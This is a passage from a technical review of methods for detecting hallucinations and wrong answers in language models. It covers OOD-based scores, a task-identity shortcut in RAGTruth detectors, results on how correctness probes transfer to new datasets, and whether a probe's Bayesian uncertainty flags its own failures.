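fDBD beats every baseline in all six columns, by between 0.010 and 0.045. The AQuA test has only 254 questions, so the gains there are uncertain. Some of the baselines compare several answers to the same question, while NCI and fDBD need just one and add less than a millisecond per token. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, NCI reached 0.682 and perplexity 0.638. The advantage can shrink on short-answer questions such as those in TriviaQA, where an answer may be only a few tokens long.

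These results show that methods from OOD detection can help predict errors, but they don't show that wrong answers are out of distribution. For Llama, both scores are logits or gaps between logits, rescaled by lengths, so they are closer to measures of confidence than of familiarity. They will probably also miss common misconceptions that the model repeats confidently, since it may have seen them many times in training.

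### The shortcut in a hallucination benchmark

Other hallucination detectors are probes trained on labelled answers, and they may not transfer to data unlike their training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied material. Human annotators marked which answers contained hallucinations. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text.

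ReDeEP was the state of the art. It combines how much the model attends to the supplied material with how much its stored knowledge alters the representation. With Llama 2 7B, one version had an AUROC of 0.732 on the whole test set, but within individual tasks it had only 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text.

A detector can score higher on the three tasks combined than on any one of them because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. Llama 2 hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-text answers, 52% of the question answers and 46% of the summaries. A detector can therefore do well by recognising only the task. If the three tasks were equally common, flagging every data-to-text answer would catch 47% of the hallucinations and flag only 12% of the answers without hallucinations, for an AUROC of 0.67. On the actual test set, this rule had an AUROC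 of 0.712 and correlated with the labels better than ReDeEP did.

The data-to-text task is also very easy to recognise because its prompts contain JSON, which is full of brackets and quotation marks. A linear probe on the last token identified these prompts perfectly. Any probe trained on the mixed data could pick up the same shortcut.

Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Logistic regression on the activations fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and ReDeEP fell to 0.516. SAPLMA, an earlier neural probe, fell from 0.749 to 0.552. The shortcut can't explain the whole drop for logistic regression, which still scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within the individual RAGTruth tasks. Whatever else that probe had learned evidently helped little on SQuAD.

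### Which probes transfer

In the later study *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results. They trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using five models, seven datasets and 19 kinds of feature. The datasets were grouped into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice, so a probe could be tested on a new dataset from the same group or from a different one.

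| Features given to the probe | Same dataset, average of five models | New dataset, same group, Qwen3-8B | New group, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio compares each part of the model's attention to the question with its attention to the answer written so far. Internal variance consists of only three numbers. Two describe how much the answer's representation varies from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the model's output.

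Raw hidden states and attention perform best on familiar data and on new datasets of the same kind. They lose this advantage when the kind of question changes, while the performance of internal variance hardly drops. A probe with thousands of inputs has many more ways to learn the quirks of one question format than a probe with three. The results with Gemma 3, another language model, followed the same broad pattern, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably, so it would be premature to treat internal variance as the best choice for every model.

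When a probe's only input is a single number, training mostly determines whether a high value predicts a correct or an incorrect answer. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite relationships, so they ranked the same test answers in nearly reverse order.

The study also tested the probes on longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. A probe on Qwen3-8B's last hidden state, trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies, scored 0.782 on other claims from that set and averaged 0.620 on eight other sets. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no training, averaged 0.682 on those eight, so it would have been the better choice here for someone without labels from the new domain.

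*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset could still tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the hidden states still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness changed between datasets. A direction that indicates a correct answer on one dataset may indicate something else on another, especially when the answers are long.

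Probes can also fail because their training questions are too easy. If a model answers nearly all of them correctly, its hidden states contain few examples of uncertainty. To create more, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, made a slightly damaged copy of the model, either by switching off random activations in its attention layers or by partly reversing its training on the easy questions. They trained the probe on the copy's hidden states and then used it on the original model.

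The training set contained 1,000 easy questions, which the original models answered with over 90% accuracy. The test sets contained difficult science questions from GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Probes trained on damaged copies of the models were notably better calibrated on the difficult questions than ordinary probes, and did only slightly worse on easy ones. The method is promising when difficult labelled data is scarce, but it depends on artificial uncertainty resembling real uncertainty closely enough for the probe to detect it.

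### Whose uncertainty a probe measures

In all these studies, the probe estimates something about the language model, such as whether its answer is right. A Gaussian process probe also estimates its own uncertainty due to limited training data. The two kinds of estimate are easy to confuse because several papers on language models call the first kind "Bayesian" or "epistemic".

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* fits Bayesian linear regressions that use each layer's activations to predict the change in every activation at the next layer. It fits one set of regressions to questions that the language model answered correctly and another to questions it got wrong. For a new question, the method calculates how probable the observed activations are under each set. A final linear model combines these probabilities into an estimate of whether the answer is right.

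The regressions represent epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over their weights. This uncertainty is about how one layer's activations predict the next layer's, and it affects the result only by widening the predicted range of each activation. It is probably small for a typical input, because the regressions were trained on nearly 100,000 questions. The final estimate of correctness is a single number with no uncertainty estimate.

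The Bayesian part also contributed little to the results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.650 with the model's top probability and 0.829 with either the Bayesian method or a linear model on the raw activations. For the other three language models, these last two methods differed by no more than about 0.001. The training and test questions both came from MMLU, so this experiment doesn't show how the methods would perform on unfamiliar data.

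Two other approaches target the language model's epistemic uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) uses a larger model to label the tokens at which a smaller one is uncertain mainly because it lacks knowledge, then trains probes to predict those labels from the smaller model's activations. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) works with models that divide processing among specialised subnetworks, called experts, and builds on earlier evidence from vision models that disagreement between experts reflects epistemic uncertainty. Both approaches could help find gaps in a language model's knowledge, but neither shows when the detector itself is given inputs it can't handle reliably.

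### Does a probe's own uncertainty rise where it fails?

No published study appears to have tested Gaussian process, ensemble or Bayesian probes on language-model activations by comparing the probe's epistemic uncertainty for each input with its mistakes on a new dataset. The transfer studies measure the mistakes but not the uncertainty.

The closest result is a version of the *SCOPE* detector that uses Monte Carlo dropout. The paper doesn't define this version's score, which may measure the average prediction, the disagreement between passes or a mixture of both. On the new Banking77 intents, its AUROC was 0.46, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary probe. If the score was meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, it didn't help identify requests that the probe couldn't handle. Its AUROC was also within 0.02 of the ordinary probe's on the newsgroup and paraphrase tests, which suggests that it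 mostly reflected the same prediction.

Outside language, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found that disagreement within an ensemble can greatly understate its prediction error. The paper examines ensembles that use frozen features to predict how a scene will change. By the tenth step, actions unlike those in the training data made the prediction error 2.6 times as large, but made disagreement only 1.2 times as large.

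Even a carefully estimated posterior would not reveal one kind of failure. Suppose a probe learns from trivia questions that a high value along some direction means a correct answer, but on mathematical problems the same values accompany wrong answers. If the new representations lie among the observations, every plausible probe makes the same confident, wrong prediction. A Gaussian process probe's latent variance would also be low, because it doesn't reflect changes in how representations relate to correctness. If *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* is right about why probes transfer badly, this failure may be common.

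Epistemic uncertainty is more likely to help when the new inputs lie in directions that the observations didn't cover. Testing how often this happens would take little compute. A researcher could fit 100 bootstrapped probes, or one Gaussian process probe, to 256 labelled trivia answers and apply them to yes-or-no questions. The researcher would then measure how well the uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones within the new dataset. A higher average uncertainty on that dataset wouldn't be enough, since uncertainty could rise equally for both. The baseline would be the probe's own top probability, which needs no extra computation and already identifies some mistakes.
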